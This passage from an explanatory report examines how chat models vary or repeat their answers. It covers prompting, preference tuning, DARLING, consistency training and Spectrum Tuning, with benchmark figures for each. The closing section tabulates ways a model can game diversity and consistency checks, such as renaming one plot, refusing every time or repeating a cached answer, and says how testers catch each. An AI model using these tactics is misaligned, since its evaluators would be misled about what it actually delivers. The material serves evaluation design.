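| Advice or opinions | 1.25 | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.85 | 4.24 |

Simply asking a model for different responses produces much of the gain. Specifying how they should differ adds the most for creative writing and advice, and it keeps factual answers consistent with each other.

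The perfect score for random generation is a fault when the task is to roll a die. Because the model is instructed to give a different option each time, its five rolls never repeat a face. Five rolls of a fair die show 3.6 different faces on average, and all five differ only 9% of the time.

Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from poor measures of both. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, more diverse outputs had much lower quality scores. When they measured functional diversity and used checklists to assess quality, they described the trade-off for GPT-4o as negligible.

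Their scores only partly support this. The loss of quality is small for creative writing, but GPT-4o's average quality score fell from 4.66 to 3.66 on design problems and from 4.41 to 3.39 on encyclopedia questions. Both averages ended up below 4, the score they describe as still "good". The encyclopedia result is more worrying because asking for another factual perspective may lead a model to stretch the facts.

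Some of the loss may come from having to fit all five responses into 1,024 tokens, which leaves about 200 for each. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them one at a time, its encyclopedia answers were more varied (3.13 different answers) and better (4.16). Generating responses one at a time is the better choice where cost allows. A deployed system would then have to pick one of the responses at random, because always showing the first would remove the added variety.

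### Why preference tuning narrows answers

Prompting works around habits that a model acquired in training. After learning to predict text, most chat models go through preference tuning, which raises the probability of answers that people or a reward model rate highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If training reached its optimum, the new probability of an answer y would be

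p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is the old probability, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two plots start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the favoured plot gets 73% of the probability. With β at 0.01, it gets more than 99.99%, so a barely noticeable preference removes the other plot. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it pushes in the same direction.

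Rewards for single answers also can't teach a model to simulate a fair coin flip. "Heads" and "tails" should get the same score, so the reward doesn't correct a model that always chooses heads.

The evidence mostly fits this account. *Spectrum Tuning* compares three models before and after their developers' instruction tuning, on seven sets of questions with known answer distributions. The tuned version was further from the known distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. *UnpredictaBench* is less clear. Its text reports that instruction tuning slightly raised the pass rate of three small models, but in its tables the rate appears to fall for two of them. Qwen3.5-2B, for instance, passed 16.6% of the text and code tasks before tuning and about 13.3% afterwards.

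### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to make variety part of the reward. DARLING, a method from 2025, generates several answers to each prompt and multiplies each answer's quality score by its average distance d from the others. Jain and colleagues adapted it by having GPT-4o judge the distance according to the prompt's category. For questions with one correct answer, they multiplied the quality score by 1 − d instead, to reward sameness.

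The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 10,000 real user prompts. The baseline is GRPO, a standard training method that rewards quality alone. The table gives the number of different answers in five samples at a temperature of 1.

| Training | One correct answer | Encyclopedia inquiry | Creative writing | Advice or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.45 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
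| GRPO | 4.00 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| GRPO with DARLING | 4.26 | 2.13 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| The same, with distance judged by category | 3.89 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

Ordinary GRPO made the open-ended answers more alike and the factual ones more varied, the opposite of what was wanted. (Jain and colleagues conclude that preference training need not reduce functional diversity, and in their tests another method, DPO, increased it on these prompts.) Judging distance by category greatly increased variety where users want it. But GPT-4o supplied both the training signal and the final count, so part of the gain may reflect the way GPT-4o classifies answers as different.

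### Training for consistency

The first column of the table is the report's only direct evidence on training a model to give consistent factual answers, and it is discouraging. Although training rewarded the model for giving the same answer, it gave 3.89 different answers, far more than before training. On a second set of prompts, chosen to cover the categories more evenly, it gave 3.68.

The reward may be part of the problem. The quality scores can be negative, and the original model's answers to these questions averaged about −0.95. If the researchers multiplied such scores by 1 − d without first making them positive, agreement would have made a negative score worse, and the model would have learned to vary its answers.

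Successfully training the model to agree with itself could have done more harm. In the earlier voting example, a model gave the right answer 35% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time. A reward for agreement alone would favour that wrong answer. The model would eventually stop giving the right answer at all, and a detector based on disagreement would stop flagging the question.

Prompting a model for sameness can make its answers consistent without making them accurate. With the category's instruction, GPT-4o gave one distinct answer to every factual question, but its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard trivia questions, was 28%, compared with 36% for plain resampling. That drop may be chance, since there were only 50 questions.

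A safer reward would give credit for correct answers and some credit for declining when the model doesn't have the answer. Without reference answers, training for agreement can reinforce the model's most common answer even when it is wrong. Developers should measure accuracy and the share of unanimous answers that are wrong before and after any such training. If consistency rises but accuracy doesn't, the training has mainly made errors harder to detect by comparing samples.

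### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* changes the training data instead of the reward. It collects more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, including survey answers from different people, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training text describes a task, then lists many outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs.

This teaches proportions because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the outputs. If 60% of the outputs are "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.98. A preference reward would instead favour whichever answer scored higher.

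The researchers trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then drew 100 answers to each of 22 tasks whose answers a program can check. Given only a description, the trained Gemma produced 40.5 different valid answers on average, compared with 6.2 for the better of the ordinary base and instruction-tuned versions. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama. The advantage held when the researchers chose the best temperature for each model.

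The trained models also matched target distributions more closely. In one test, the model is given the contents of an urn and has to simulate a draw. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.021 for the trained Gemma, 0.071 for the base model and 0.185 for the instruction-tuned one. Over all 21 comparisons, the method beat the base model in ten, tied in ten and lost in one.

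The method cannot yet replace a chat model. On general ability, the trained models resembled the base models and were usually worse than the instruction-tuned ones. On NoveltyBench prompts, the trained Gemma gave more usable and distinct answers than either the base or the instruction-tuned model. On Infinity-Chat prompts, it did no better than the base model and often did not follow requirements such as "in five words". The method is therefore better suited to tasks such as generating varied test data than to a public chatbot.

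### Passing in form only

Once a requirement becomes a target, a model can meet it without giving users what they need.

| What the samples do | What they seem to satisfy | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Retell one plot with new names or wording | Variety | Label the plot of each story |
| List the same five gifts in every answer | Variety | Enforce the request for a single gift, and compare answers across samples |
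| Return false or incoherent answers | Variety | Remove unacceptable answers before counting |
| Run through the faces of a die in order | A target distribution | Use separate calls, and test the order |
| Reply "some time in the 1990s" | One correct meaning cluster | State the required precision |
| Decline every time | Consistency | Report refusals separately |
| Repeat a stored answer | Consistency | Turn off the cache |

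Responses that list several options are the hardest case, because sometimes a list is what the user wants. A list of five gifts is a good answer to "Give me some ideas", but a poor one to "Just one" because it leaves the choice to the user. In the second case, a tester who counts every item would also report high variety, even if the model gave the same list every time.

The final test should use new prompts and a judge, preferably a person, that was not used in training. Otherwise, a high score may only show that the model has learned what one judge counts as different.
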